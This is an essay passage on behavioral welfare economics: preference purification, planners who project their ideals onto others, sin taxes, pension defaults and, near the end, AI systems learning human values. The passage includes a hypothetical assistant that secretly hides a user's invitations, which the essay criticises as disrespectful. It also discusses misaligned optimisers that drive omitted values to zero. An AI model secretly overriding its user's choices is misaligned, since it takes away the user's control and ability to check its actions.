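Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. To test whether such an agent would have the preferences that purification is meant to recover, they imagine Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the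 fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not determine how much pleasure is worth how much health. If they don't, he can take whichever food is more prominent, as Joe does, without making an error of reasoning.

If we insisted that a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a preference where Joe has none, and we would have no reason to call it Joe's true preference.

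In their cafeteria argument, Thaler and Sunstein say the director can't just give customers what they want, because customers have no true preferences independent of the layout. But she is also supposed to make customers better off by their own judgement, and for that their judgement can't depend on the layout.

Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed an explicit method of purification. They consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor uses the answers to estimate how the patient weights probabilities and losses, removes both kinds of weighting as biases, and chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility.

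Suppose this patient squares probabilities, like the cautious person in Buchak's theory. Without surgery, she is certain of an outcome worth 1 to her. Surgery offers a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 2 and a 40 percent chance of one worth 0.

Surgery, with her own weights = 0.6² × 2 = 0.72

Surgery, after the correction = 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

Suppose a patient would refuse a surgery out of caution about its risks, but her doctor treats that caution as a bias, corrects for it, and operates. If Buchak is right that such caution can be reasonable, this method of correction itself leads the doctor to mistake a value for a bias.

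Hausman also rejects this method because it assumes what it needs to prove. He thinks we can often tell what matters to someone without imagining a rational agent inside them. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can infer that his health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do.

*‘On the Econ within’* (Infante et al., 2016) answers that Joe's view may depend on when we ask him. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but at the counter he thinks that small pleasures matter too and that people can be too strict about their resolutions. If he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. We could ask him which view represents his true self, but his answer could also depend on where he is when we ask.

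Hausman's reply works if Joe gives the same answer in every setting. If he says, even while buying the cake, that he wishes he wouldn't, we can tell that something has gone wrong without assuming an inner agent. But the reply fails if his answer changes with the setting, and we can't know whether it does if we have only asked him in front of the mirror.

Hausman also suggests running experiments that present the options without bias, but it is hard to say what an unbiased presentation would be. We could ask someone to choose between two options, or ask how much money each is worth to them and see which they value more. Neither method is obviously biased, yet the two methods give systematically different answers for some pairs of options.

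Thoma, who would instead judge welfare by people's choices, describes a dilemma for anyone who relies on true preferences. If true preferences are real states of mind, everyone who makes Allais's choices is acting against their better judgement, which is implausible. If they are only what people would want in ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what people want now. For example, someone who knew everything might not want to read, but that wouldn't justify taking books away from someone who knows little.

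A later defence of purification, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, avoids the inner agent by relying on structural rationality (roughly, whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how they reason). But preferring cake to fruit is as coherent as preferring fruit to cake, so the planner still has to find out which preference is Joe's.

### What a planner would have to know

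Even if Joe does have a stable preference, others may not know what it is. John Stuart Mill thought that ordinary people know far more about their own good than anyone else can. He argued that when society overrules them, it relies on general presumptions that may be wrong or may not fit the case. Friedrich Hayek based his argument for liberty mainly on planners' ignorance of what choosers know.

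In "The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism" (2009), Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman developed this into a detailed objection to nudging. They argue that a planner needs to know what people truly prefer, how strong their biases are, how much they already compensate for those biases, how the biases interact, and how all of this varies from person to person.

A planner who corrects for a bias could make people worse off if they already compensate for it. Suppose Joe would eat six cakes a month if he felt no temptation and ten if he always gave in, but he carries only enough cash for six. A planner who sees him eat six, and knows that temptation usually adds four, will wrongly steer him towards two. Biases can also cancel out. Someone who worries too much about illness but thinks too little about the future may take about the right care of their health. Correcting only the worry would then lead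 them to take too little.

But the planner only needs to know enough to improve on the current arrangement. Supporters of "asymmetric paternalism" look for measures that greatly help people who make mistakes and do little harm to everyone else. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) suggests asking what people choose when they are well informed, when they have to make an active choice, when they are free of biases such as unrealistic optimism, and when they consider all the relevant features of the options.

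One of Sunstein's examples is a driver who buys a new car but turns down a $75 safety package that includes a rear-view camera. If most drivers who have used such a camera would pay $75 for one, her refusal was probably a mistake. But to find out what people choose when they are free of present bias, a planner must first decide which of their choices show that bias.

Sunstein also distinguishes correcting people's means from correcting their ends. He compares good steering to a satnav, which helps drivers reach a destination they have chosen. But he recognises that this distinction has the same weakness as Bernheim's distinction between direct and indirect judgements. If the end is simply a good life, a planner could override someone's choice of snack, spouse or career and still claim to respect that end.

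### Planners who make mistakes

Planners have biases too, and the economist Edward Glaeser argued in 2006 that they may make worse decisions than the people they want to help. An official choosing for a million strangers has less reason to think carefully than someone choosing their own car, because the official loses almost nothing by choosing badly, while the buyer is stuck with the wrong car. Companies may also find it cheaper to persuade a few officials than a million customers.

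This argument is weaker when people get little chance to learn from their mistakes, as with saving for retirement. Companies can also profit from their customers' biases, so if no one intervenes, sellers who understand those biases very well may exploit them.

Even planners with nothing to gain may choose badly for others. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) asked 303 participants in Cologne to decide which options would be available to people in a later session. One menu looked like this:

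| Option | Today | In six months |
|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 |
| Middle | €2 | €9 |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 |

The 303 planners could remove one or two of the three options. They could also send a message or mark an option as inadvisable, so they didn't have to remove it just to express an opinion. The people they were choosing for ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so removing an option couldn't save them the effort of resisting it. They then received the remaining option they had ranked highest.

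Planners removed the least patient option 33 percent of the time, the middle one 12 percent and the most patient one 5 percent. About 38 percent of planners never removed an option. When planners restricted someone, they said having fewer options was better for that person 65 percent of the time and worse about a quarter of the time.

Few of the planners seem to have been trying to correct present bias. When the researchers delayed every payment by a week, so that no option offered immediate money, planners imposed just as many restrictions. But they did pay attention to what people wanted, requiring more patience from someone who regretted being impatient than from someone who was happy about it.

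Ambuehl and colleagues wanted to know whether planners project their own mistakes or ideals onto others. If planners project their mistakes, they will protect others from temptations they themselves give in to, so the least patient planners should be the strictest. If they project their ideals, the most patient should be the strictest. The table compares the most and least patient planners, excluding those who never restricted anyone.

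| What the researchers measured | Most patient planners compared with the least patient |
|---|---|
| The most they let someone take today | €1.04 less |
| The amount they gave someone today when they had to choose for them | €1.59 less |
| The amount they expected people to take today if free to choose | €1.27 less |

The most patient planners were the strictest, which suggests that they were projecting their ideals onto others. Planners who never removed an option seem to have done this too, because when they had to choose for someone, their choices followed their own patience about as closely as other planners' choices did. They had similar ideas to the other planners about what was good for people but were unwilling to impose them.

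The last row of the table shows that planners also expected others to choose as they would. As a result, patient planners often underestimated how many people their restrictions would affect. Among the most patient quarter, 29.5 percent did so, compared with 9 percent of the least patient quarter. On average, though, planners overestimated the effect, expecting to constrain 9.5 percent of people when they actually constrained 5.6 percent.

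Real planners have more information than participants in a laboratory, and they may project their own preferences onto others less. But the pattern appears elsewhere. People in the study who drank less were more willing to support higher alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction, and Ambuehl and colleagues cite evidence that financial advisers steer clients towards the investments they choose for themselves.

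Telling planners what people want helps only partly. In a follow-up experiment, *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), planners who learned the other person's preference used it, but they gave their own preference similar weight. They were also more likely to impose an option simply because it was risk-free. Planners tended to prefer risk-free options themselves, so some of what looks like projection may be a belief that safe options suit everyone.

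Projection makes value-as-bias errors systematic. Ambuehl and colleagues define a person's mistake as u − c, where c is what the person would choose and u is what the planner believes would be best for them. Suppose instead that u is what would really be best for the person, and that the planner's estimate of it is a mixture of u and the planner's own ideal, v, with a weight of λ on v. Then

estimated ideal = (1 − λ)u + λv

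estimated mistake = (u − c) + λ(v − u)

The final term is the error from projection. Suppose the planner thinks people should save 15 percent of their income, and λ is one half. Someone whose ideal is to save 8 percent, and who saves that much, has made no mistake, but the planner sees a mistake of 3.5 percentage points. Better records of what this person saves won't reduce the error, because it comes from the planner's view of what they should save.

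Projection pushes everyone towards the planner's ideal, whereas random errors would push some people to save too much and others too little. Projection does the most damage to people whose values differ most from the planner's. It leads mainly to value-as-bias errors if planners are more patient than the people they plan for, as Bernheim suspects economists are. A planner who cares little about saving makes the opposite error, and overlooks part of the problem when someone who wants to save 15 percent saves only 8. A committee won't correct these errors if its members all have similar values.

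### Steering and respect

Some critics object to steering even when the planner is right about what people want. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron worries about what happens to our self-respect when others manipulate our choices for our own good. Hausman and Brynn Welch make a similar point about autonomy, which they define as people's control over their own evaluations and choices. Giving people reasons leaves them in control. But if a planner enrols people in a pension because they are unlikely to get round to leaving it, the planner is using a flaw in how they decide.

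Thaler and Sunstein can reply that anyone who dislikes the pension may leave it, which is an advantage over compulsion. But a default that relies on inertia works only because many people don't use their freedom to refuse.

Infante and colleagues point out that the objection that nudges bypass people's control also seems to need an inner rational agent. People's choices always depend partly on their psychology, so it is hard to say whose control the planner has bypassed. But we can object to how the planner treats people without imagining such an agent. A friend who hides the biscuits at your request is helping you with your plan, but you have a reason to complain if she hides them because she has decided what you should weigh, even if you eat the same number either way.

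Some ways of steering avoid most of this objection. A calorie label gives customers information and lets them decide what to do with it. An employer can explain why it chose a default and remind employees that they can opt out.

### The costs of leaving people alone

Critics of steering can't ask a cafeteria director to have no influence on what her customers eat, because the food has to go somewhere. If she puts the cake at the front to avoid being paternalistic, they will eat more cake. But that doesn't mean she should rely on her own view of what is good for them. She could change the layout from time to time, or ask her customers what they want at the front. The fact that she can't avoid influencing them also doesn't support a ban or a tax, because a government can avoid imposing those.

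Kőszegi and Rabin turn the charge of paternalism against economists who refuse to study mistakes. These economists still tell students and officials which policies are efficient, assuming that people choose rationally. If they avoid other analyses because they fear the government interventions that might follow, they are deciding, for the public's own good, what it should know. Kőszegi and Rabin call this "heavy paternalism" and think studying mistakes would make economists humbler.

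In one experiment, long-term heroin addicts said how much they would pay for a dose of a heroin substitute at a set time in the future. Those who weren't craving the drug when asked offered less than those who were, although both groups were choosing for the same future situation. If experienced addicts underestimate cravings they don't currently feel, sixteen-year-olds who have never been addicted may do so too. An economist who refuses on principle to consider this will treat a teenager's decision to smoke as an informed preference, and risks mistaking a bias for a value.

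By 2020, Sunstein himself was calling for humility. He proposed that outsiders adopt a working presumption that people are the best judges of their own well-being, if they are adequately informed and "sufficiently free of behavioral biases". He hopes people can agree on this even if they disagree about what well-being is.

Part of Sunstein's reason is that people care about more than how they feel. He describes a professional tennis player who no longer finds the game much fun but wants to see how good she can become. A planner who measured her welfare only by her happiness would want to correct her, and Sunstein thinks that would be wrong. He allows planners to question a person's ends if those ends lead to a life that is bad on any reasonable view. But he believes there are many ways to live well, so planners should be slow to question them.

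How much the presumption protects people depends on how we interpret "sufficiently free". A planner who attributes every surprising choice to bias could accept the presumption and still override almost anyone's choices.

### Harm and disrespect

A value-as-bias error can harm someone, wrong them, or both. It harms them if they end up with less of what they care about. It wrongs them if the adviser had no right to treat their decision as a mistake. If an assistant hides a party invitation from someone and the party is then cancelled, that person has lost nothing but still has good reason to be angry. Conversely, a doctor who does their best to work out what an unconscious patient would want may harm the patient without wronging them.

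An adviser can wrong someone in this way even when the correction isn't an error. If going out really is a bias, the person may end up with a cleaner house and still resent that the assistant hid the invitation. Disrespect is therefore a cost of correcting people without their agreement, whether or not the adviser is right about them. We can call this cost D and add it to the earlier rule, in which p is the probability of a bias and V and B are the harms of a value-as-bias error and a bias-as-value error. Correcting the person is then the better bet when

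(1 − p)V + D < pB

p > (V + D) / (V + B)

If V and B are both 1, the threshold is 0.5 when D is 0 and 0.6 when D is 0.2. If D is as large as B, the threshold is 1, and no amount of evidence would justify the correction. If the person asked the assistant to hold back invitations, D is close to zero.

Letting someone follow a bias usually doesn't disrespect them in this way, although a seller who knowingly exploits the bias wrongs them. Some people see respect as a moral constraint, so they would refuse to weigh disrespect against benefits.

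### Advisers that are not governments

Some of these objections are weaker when the adviser is an AI system that learns what one person wants. It doesn't have to find a single default for millions of people, so differences between them matter less. It can ask its user questions, and the user can often ignore its advice or stop using it. It also avoids the problem of officials' incentives, though the company that built it has its own interests.

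The doubt about true preferences applies fully to programs that explain behaviour by combining a reward function with a choice model. Such a program divides a person in much the same way as preference purification does. The reward function describes what the inner agent wants, and the choice model describes the shell around it. If Joe has no settled preference between cake and fruit, a program that gives each food a single score will still rank them.

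A program can learn to project other people's savings goals, even though it has none of its own. When developers train or test it, people have to decide which judgements count as biased. If those people are more patient than the program's users, it can learn to treat the users' impatience as a mistake. Asking a language model to identify the biased judgements, as Horter and colleagues do, may not avoid this, because the model learned from human writing and ratings. If many people use the same system, it could push them all towards the same ideals.

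An AI system can also be disrespectful without a government's power. An assistant that secretly hides invitations takes control away from its user, who may never find out. Asking first would avoid most of this objection, and it is far easier for an assistant with one user than for a government with millions of citizens.

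## What each error costs when governments set taxes and defaults

A government that taxes fizzy drinks can't ask each customer whether they want help to drink less. It charges the same tax to people who drink more than they think they should and to people who have considered the sugar and still want the drink. But a government can correct people a little by keeping the tax low, while an assistant handling an invitation must either pass it on or hide it. The harm from misjudging what people want depends on how large the tax is.

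### A tax on a tempting drink

Suppose each bottle of a drink does the drinker $1 of harm later in life. Unbiased people take this harm into account when they buy, and biased people ignore it. The harm per bottle that a person ignores, b, is 1 for a biased person and 0 for an unbiased one. Each further bottle is worth k less to the drinker than the one before, and people keep buying until the next bottle is worth no more than it seems to cost them. The government adds a tax of t per bottle and returns the revenue in equal shares, regardless of how much each person buys.

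If t equals b, the person pays exactly what they were ignoring and buys the right amount. With any other tax, they miss the right amount by (t − b)/k bottles. The first of these bottles hardly matters, because it is worth almost exactly what it really costs. The last one costs them the whole gap between t and b. On average, each bottle costs them half the gap, so

welfare loss = ½ × (t − b) × (t − b)/k = (t − b)²/(2k)

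Economists have long measured the harm done by ordinary taxes as the area of a triangle on a graph of supply and demand, named after the economist Arnold Harberger. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes this method and how economists now adapt it for buyers who make mistakes.

If k is 0.5, each bottle is worth 50 cents less than the last. With no tax, a biased person drinks two bottles too many and loses $1. With a tax of $1, an unbiased person drinks two bottles too few and also loses $1. These losses exclude the tax payments, because the refund returns them to the population as a whole.

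In this model the two errors cost the same, so a government choosing between no tax and the full tax should impose the tax only if more than half the population is biased. But the costs are equal only because we gave both people the same k. If unbiased people responded half as strongly to the price, wrongly taxing them would cost 50 cents each, and if they responded twice as strongly, it would cost $2. So we can't conclude from the model that either error is generally worse.

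### Why a small correction is cheap

Now suppose that a quarter of the population is biased.

| Tax per bottle | Loss to a biased person | Loss to an unbiased person | Average loss per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $0 | $0.25 |
| 10 cents | $0.81 | $0.01 | $0.21 |
| 25 cents | $0.5625 | $0.0625 | $0.1875 |
| 50 cents | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| $1 | $0 | $1.00 | $0.75 |

The full tax is three times as bad as no tax, but a tax of 25 cents is better than either. To see that it is the best tax, write the average loss as

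0.25 × (1 − t)² + 0.75 × t²

This is smallest at t = 0.25, where its slope, 2t − 0.5, is zero. The same calculation applies to a single person who has a one in four chance of being biased. Under our earlier rule, an adviser would leave that person alone, because the only options it covers are full correction and none.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, explain why a small tax helps biased people much more than it hurts unbiased people. The first 10 cents of tax save a biased person 19 cents and cost an unbiased person 1 cent. The unbiased person gives up only drinks that were barely worth buying, while the biased person gives up drinks that were worth about a dollar less than their true cost. As the tax rises, this advantage shrinks and then reverses. Raising it from 90 cents to $1 saves the biased person 1 cent and costs the unbiased person 19 cents.

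O'Donoghue and Rabin conjecture that even a 20 or 30 percent tax on potato chips would do little harm if the government were completely wrong and nobody was biased. They also calculate that slight biases can justify substantial taxes. If the health cost of a bag is twice its price, and half of buyers give the total cost only 90 percent of the weight they should, the best tax is about 15 percent of the price. If only a fifth of buyers are biased, the best tax is still 5.6 percent.

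This argument largely holds even if we think overriding a value is much worse than indulging a bias. If we count each dollar lost by an unbiased person four times, the best tax in our example falls from 25 cents to about 8. A fixed cost is a more serious problem. The best tax gains only 6.25 cents per person, so if collecting it costs more than that, or if people's resentment at being taxed for their own good outweighs that gain, the government should not tax the drink.

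In the example, a quarter of people ignore $1 of harm, so the best tax is the average ignored harm, 25 cents. *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes* (Haavio and Kotakorpi, 2007) shows that under mild conditions the best tax is higher than this average. This can happen if biased people respond more strongly to the price. If they respond twice as strongly as everyone else, the best tax rises to 40 cents.

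### Who pays the tax

Biased people in the example drink two bottles more than unbiased people, so they pay more tax, but everyone gets the same refund. With a 25-cent tax, an unbiased person gets back 12.5 cents more than they paid and loses 6.25 cents by drinking less, so they end up 6.25 cents better off. A biased person pays 37.5 cents more than they get back but gains 43.75 cents by drinking less, so they also end up 6.25 cents better off. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that both groups can gain this way, although in other cases the tax takes more from biased people than they gain by drinking less.

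The refund doesn't protect everyone whose values the government mistakes for a bias. A rare enthusiast might take the harm fully into account but love the drink enough to buy as many bottles as a biased person does. Like the biased person, the enthusiast pays 37.5 cents more than they get back. They lose another 6.25 cents by cutting down, and get nothing in return. The unbiased people who gain are those who don't care much for the drink.

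O'Donoghue and Rabin propose a licence that would help the enthusiast. The government sets a high tax on chips but sells a one-cent licence that exempts the holder from the tax in future. People who want to eat chips next month buy the licence, and people who want to stop don't. If everyone knows their future tastes, they all then eat what they wanted when they planned ahead.

Some people would lose the licence or never get round to buying it. Others might buy one while craving chips and overestimate how much they would want them later. The licence also favours people's plans over what they want in the moment, which Bernheim would question.

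### An estimate for soda

To set a tax, someone has to estimate how much harm people ignore. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, estimated this for sugary drinks in the United States, using records of household purchases and a survey of people's nutrition knowledge and self-control. They estimate that the best nationwide tax is between 1 and 2.1 cents per ounce, or roughly 12 to 25 cents on a 12-ounce can. A city's best tax could be as much as 60 percent lower, because residents can shop outside the city.

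Only part of this tax is meant to correct a bias. In *Section 6*, a set of lecture slides, Cohen (2021) breaks the tax's effect on welfare into the usual loss from taxing a purchase, the harm drinkers do to others, and the harm they do to themselves but don't take into account.

The last part is the hardest to measure. *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Naik and Reck, 2024) describes the general method, which is to find people who seem free of the bias, such as experts, and treat their choices as a guide to what everyone else would choose without it. This works only if expertise is unrelated to taste. Suppose people who never liked sweet drinks are more likely to study nutrition. Nutrition experts would then drink less soda than others even if nobody were biased, and a researcher who attributed the whole difference to bias would count other people's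 liking for soda as a mistake and recommend too high a tax. Planners who project their own tastes onto others, as many did in Ambuehl and colleagues' experiment, may not notice this error.

Many people object to soda taxes because they fall most heavily on the poor. Allcott and colleagues find that caring more about the poor can be a reason for a *higher* tax, if poorer people are more biased or respond more to the price, because they gain more from drinking less. But caring more about the poor also makes it more harmful to misjudge their bias. If poorer people drink more soda because they like it more, the tax takes money from them and gives them no health benefit they hadn't already weighed.

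### Measures that cost other people little

In *Regulation for Conservatives*, Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) proposed asymmetric paternalism as a test that both supporters and opponents of regulation could accept. A measure passes if it greatly helps people who err and does little harm to everyone else. They applied the test to retirement saving, consumer protection and family law, where they thought some existing rules already met it.

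The test reduces how much we need to know about who is biased. Suppose a measure is worth $100 to each person who errs and costs everyone else $1. By our earlier rule, it is worthwhile if more than about 1 percent of people are making the mistake, so we don't need to know whether the true figure is 20 percent or 60 percent.

Enrolling new employees in a pension that they can easily leave seems to be a cautious policy, because someone who would never have got round to joining gains years of savings, while someone who doesn't want the pension only has to sign a form. O'Donoghue and Rabin also give easily changed defaults as an example of this kind of policy.

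Korobkin (2009) points out in *Libertarian Welfarism* that if a law requires airbags in every new car, some buyers would be better off, by their own standards, without the airbags and with the money to spend on a trip. The government can't realistically write a separate rule for each buyer, so it has to harm these buyers to help the rest. That doesn't make the law wrong, since airbags also protect passengers who had no say in buying the car, and the benefits to careless buyers may be large. But to defend the law, we have to estimate how many buyers are making a mistake and how much the mistake harms them.

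The pension passes only if signing the form really costs people little. Employees often behave as if it costs them a great deal.

### Reluctance to leave a default

In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck (2020) study what an employer should do when it doesn't know why people stick with a default. "Normative ambiguity" is uncertainty about whether something that influences a choice should count when we assess the person's welfare. Here the influence is reluctance to switch, which should count if it reflects real effort and worry but not if it is an oversight or a bias.

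In their model, a worker leaves the default only if the benefit of switching is greater than γ, which they call the "as-if" cost because the worker acts as if switching costs that much. A fraction π of this cost is real. If π is 1, switching is as unpleasant as the worker's behaviour suggests, and if π is 0, it isn't unpleasant at all. We can estimate γ, but not π, from what people choose under different defaults.

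Suppose a worker's as-if cost is $1,000 and the default leaves her $300 worse off than her favourite contribution rate, so she stays with the default. If her reluctance is a bias, making her choose would gain her $300. If it is a real cost, making her choose would leave her $700 worse off, because she would go through $1,000 of trouble for a $300 benefit.

More generally, if the default leaves someone g worse off than their favourite option would, wrongly leaving them alone makes them worse off by g, and wrongly making them choose makes them worse off by γ − g. The better the default suits people, the smaller g is, and the more harm an employer risks doing by treating their reluctance to choose as a bias.

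An employer can make people choose by requiring a decision from every new employee, or by setting a default so bad that everybody leaves it. Goldin and Reck prove that if nearly all of people's reluctance to leave a default is bias, making them choose is better than any ordinary default, because everyone gets what they want and choosing is a real burden for almost nobody. If nearly all of the reluctance reflects a real burden, making people choose is worse than every ordinary default. The best policy is then usually the default that the fewest people leave, but it may not be if, for example, those who stay have very different needs from those who leave.

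They applied this to an American firm that adds 50 cents to every dollar an employee contributes, up to 6 percent of pay. For an employee on the median salary of $40,000, the average as-if cost was $2,028. Among ordinary defaults from 0 to 15 percent, a 6 percent contribution was best however much of the reluctance was real, and the fewest employees opted out of it. But whether it was better than making employees choose depended on π.

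The table shows the average yearly loss at the median salary, compared with an ideal in which everyone gets their preferred rate without effort.

| Policy | If the reluctance is a bias | If the reluctance is a real cost |
|---|---|---|
| Default of 6 percent | About $160 | About $200 |
| Everyone has to choose | $0 | About $1,760 |

If an employer keeps the default because it wrongly assumes the cost is real, its employees lose about $160 each. If it makes them choose because it wrongly assumes their reluctance is a bias, each ends up about $1,560 worse off than under the default. By our earlier rule, the employer should therefore make people choose only if it is more than about 91 percent sure that the reluctance is a bias.

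Goldin and Reck nevertheless suspect that making people choose is the better policy at this firm. It is better if the real cost of choosing averages less than $162, or 8 percent of the as-if cost. An employee on the median salary earns about $19 an hour, so choosing would have to take more than eight hours to cost that much. The forms usually take less than an hour. Even if the whole decision took two hours, employees would have to value their time at about $80 an hour for the default to be better.

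This evidence is persuasive, though it doesn't fully cover how much people dislike thinking about pensions. Without the evidence, if we considered every value of π from 0 to 1 equally likely, making people choose would cost them 2.3 percent of pay on average, compared with 0.4 percent for the default. This difference gives the employer a strong reason to respect people's reluctance, but good evidence about how long the task takes can outweigh it.

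People may also choose badly when they are made to choose. Goldin and Reck find that if employees who choose for themselves save, on average, about 7 percent less than they should, the default is better than making them choose, even if their reluctance to switch is entirely a bias. Requiring a choice would overcome that bias but expose them to a different mistake, saving too little.

Correcting a bias can also do harm through its effect on prices. Rees-Jones describes a study by the economist Benjamin Handel of employees choosing health insurance at a large American firm. They behaved as if switching plans cost about $2,000, and many stayed in a plan even after another one became better in every circumstance, so Handel was probably right to call their inertia a bias. In his model, employees gained a lot from switching more readily if prices stayed fixed. But when he let prices adjust in the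 model, healthier employees left the generous plans, the price of those plans rose, and overall welfare fell.

### Planning for the worst case

The tax and default calculations require a probability that people are biased, and a planner may have no good way to choose one. Naik and Reck consider a cautious planner who accepts a range of probabilities and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable one.

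For defaults like the firm's, this usually means keeping an ordinary default rather than making people choose. In Naik and Reck's model, the cautious planner makes people choose only if that is the better policy throughout the planner's range. The firm's figures show why, since the loss under the 6 percent default hardly depends on whether the reluctance is real, while the loss from making people choose could be anywhere from zero to $1,760.

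For taxes, caution can have the opposite effect. Naik and Reck show that the cautious planner moves the tax towards whichever reading implies that people are worse off. With a tempting drink, that is the bias reading, because each bottle then does harm that the buyer hasn't counted. In our example, if the planner thinks the probability of bias is between 10 and 40 percent, the cautious tax is 40 cents, the highest in the range. A planner who can't rule out any probability would impose the full $1, although this does the most damage if people turn out to be unbiased.

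This caution seems strange, and it comes from guarding against the worst outcome rather than the worst mistake. We could instead choose the tax that minimizes the largest possible regret (the shortfall from the best possible result). If we have no idea how likely the person is to be biased, that tax is 50 cents, and the loss is 25 cents whether the person is biased or not. Caution alone therefore doesn't tell a government whether to respect a doubtful preference, because the answer depends on what the government most wants to avoid.

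Occasionally the same policy is best whether people's behavior reflects a mistake or a preference. Naik and Reck give an example based on work by Daniel Reck and Arthur Seibold on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. People judge losses from a reference point, such as what they are used to or what they expected. Economists disagree about whether the extra weight is a bias or a real part of how people experience losing something.

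Suppose a pension scheme labels 65 the normal retirement age, and a worker who would otherwise retire at 63 stays on because a pension below the "normal" one feels like a loss. If that feeling is a bias, she works two years too long, but if it is a preference, she is avoiding a loss that would really hurt her. A government that could move her reference point to 63 wouldn't need to know whether the feeling was a bias or a preference, because she would retire at 63 and feel no loss.

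In the simplest version of Naik and Reck's model, setting the reference point at what the person would choose without loss aversion is always best. But if each further loss hurts less than the one before, a government that was sure loss aversion was a bias might prefer a reference point so far out of reach that people stop trying to avoid the loss and choose sensibly. This would be a terrible policy if the losses do hurt. Even the more moderate reference point requires a government to know when the worker would have retired without loss aversion, and to have more control over what feels normal to her than any government is likely to have.

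## The argument that losing a value is worse than keeping a bias

In the tax example, the two errors cost the same as long as biased and unbiased people respond equally to the price. Stuart Armstrong thinks the balance changes when a powerful AI system acts on what it has learned about us. In a 2019 blog post, *The low cost of human preference incoherence*, he explains why he would put people's quirks, and even their biases, into the goals of such a system when many philosophers would tidy them away. His argument has three premises:

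1. If a powerful system optimises for all of our values except one, it may destroy the one it lacks.
2. If a bias gets in among our values by mistake, it carries limited weight, because the system balances it against all the others.
3. Biases are incoherent, so a capable system can satisfy them cheaply.

If the argument's premises are true, the cost of losing a value (V in our earlier rule) is much larger than the cost of keeping a bias (B), so a designer who can't tell whether a tendency is a bias or a value should usually keep it.

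### Bread prices and the fear of terrorism

Armstrong supports the last two premises with an analogy. A government caps the price of bread once and never revises the rule. Bakers gradually shrink their loaves and sell more cake, or something close to cake, in place of the more expensive breads. Customers end up with a slightly worse mix of bread and cake, but the losses are small. If the government kept adding rules, first about the size and quality of loaves and then about cake, it could make the price control work, but the losses would be large.

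He thinks a bias among an AI system's goals would be like the single rule. It would be weaker than a law, because the system would weigh it against everything else people want. It would also apply unevenly, because biases don't generalise consistently. Large organisations already work around some of our quirks. Most people hate trading some lives against others, for example, but health services do it all the time, through procedures that spare any one person from making the decision.

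Terrorism is a harder case because Armstrong accepts that our obsession with it is costly, though he partly blames inefficient governments. An AI system that had to keep people alive and also respect their fear could put on spectacular security displays to make them feel safer, while giving deaths from terrorism as little extra priority as possible. It might even calm people's reaction to attacks, which would make the attacks less effective. A more capable system would have more ways to satisfy the bias while giving up less elsewhere.

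Armstrong calls this "reasoning by weak analogy" and says the question needs more work. The analogy is weakest for biases that do generalise. Temptation favours whatever treat is nearest, so a system that mistook it for a value would have to satisfy it at the doughnut shop, at the bakery and with the biscuits at work. This case is more like the government that keeps extending its rules.

### What happens to a missing value

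The first premise draws on Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he imagines a mind that has almost all of our values but lacks boredom, the desire not to keep doing the same thing, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another mind cares about the feelings we enjoy but not about whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it hasn't.

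Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one value whose omission would ruin the future, though he doesn't think every omission would. He also expects the loss to be permanent, because nobody would be left who wanted the value back.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when leaving something a person cares about out of a machine's goal must end badly. In the paper's model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Each feature has a lowest possible level, and resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The person gives a machine a goal that includes only some of the features, and the machine keeps changing the world to score higher on that goal.

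If this process converges, every feature left out of the machine's goal ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could reduce it further, use the freed resources for something in its goal, and score higher.

Their example is a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value of the site is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, so the best result is 5 for each, or 20 in total. Suppose the site starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18. The designers tell the ranking system to maximise revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The total may rise at first as the four levels even out. But the system ends up with about 7.1 for each of its two targets and, if the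 other two features can't go below zero, zero for each of those. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must either require more resources than are available or make the world bad. This holds, for example, when each further unit of a feature adds less and less value relative to the resources it takes. Second, some unmentioned feature must be able to fall low enough.

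Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds these conditions both too weak and too strong. They are too weak because the first can hold even when omitting a feature does no harm, which can happen if that feature can't fall very far. In one example, someone cares equally about happiness and beauty, has 2 units of each, and asks a machine to maximise happiness alone. Beauty falls to zero, but happiness rises to about 4.25, so the total goes up. If the person had started with 3 units of each, the total would have gone down. The conditions are too strong because they exclude any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though omitting a value can still do serious harm in such cases.

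The simpler condition Neth suggests is that we already have some of the missing feature, and that every achievable world with as little of it as possible is worse than the one we have. If so, a machine that fully optimises without that feature leaves us worse off than if it had done nothing. The condition seems to hold for friendship or freedom but is much less plausible for a liking for one brand of jam, so the first premise doesn't apply equally to every preference.

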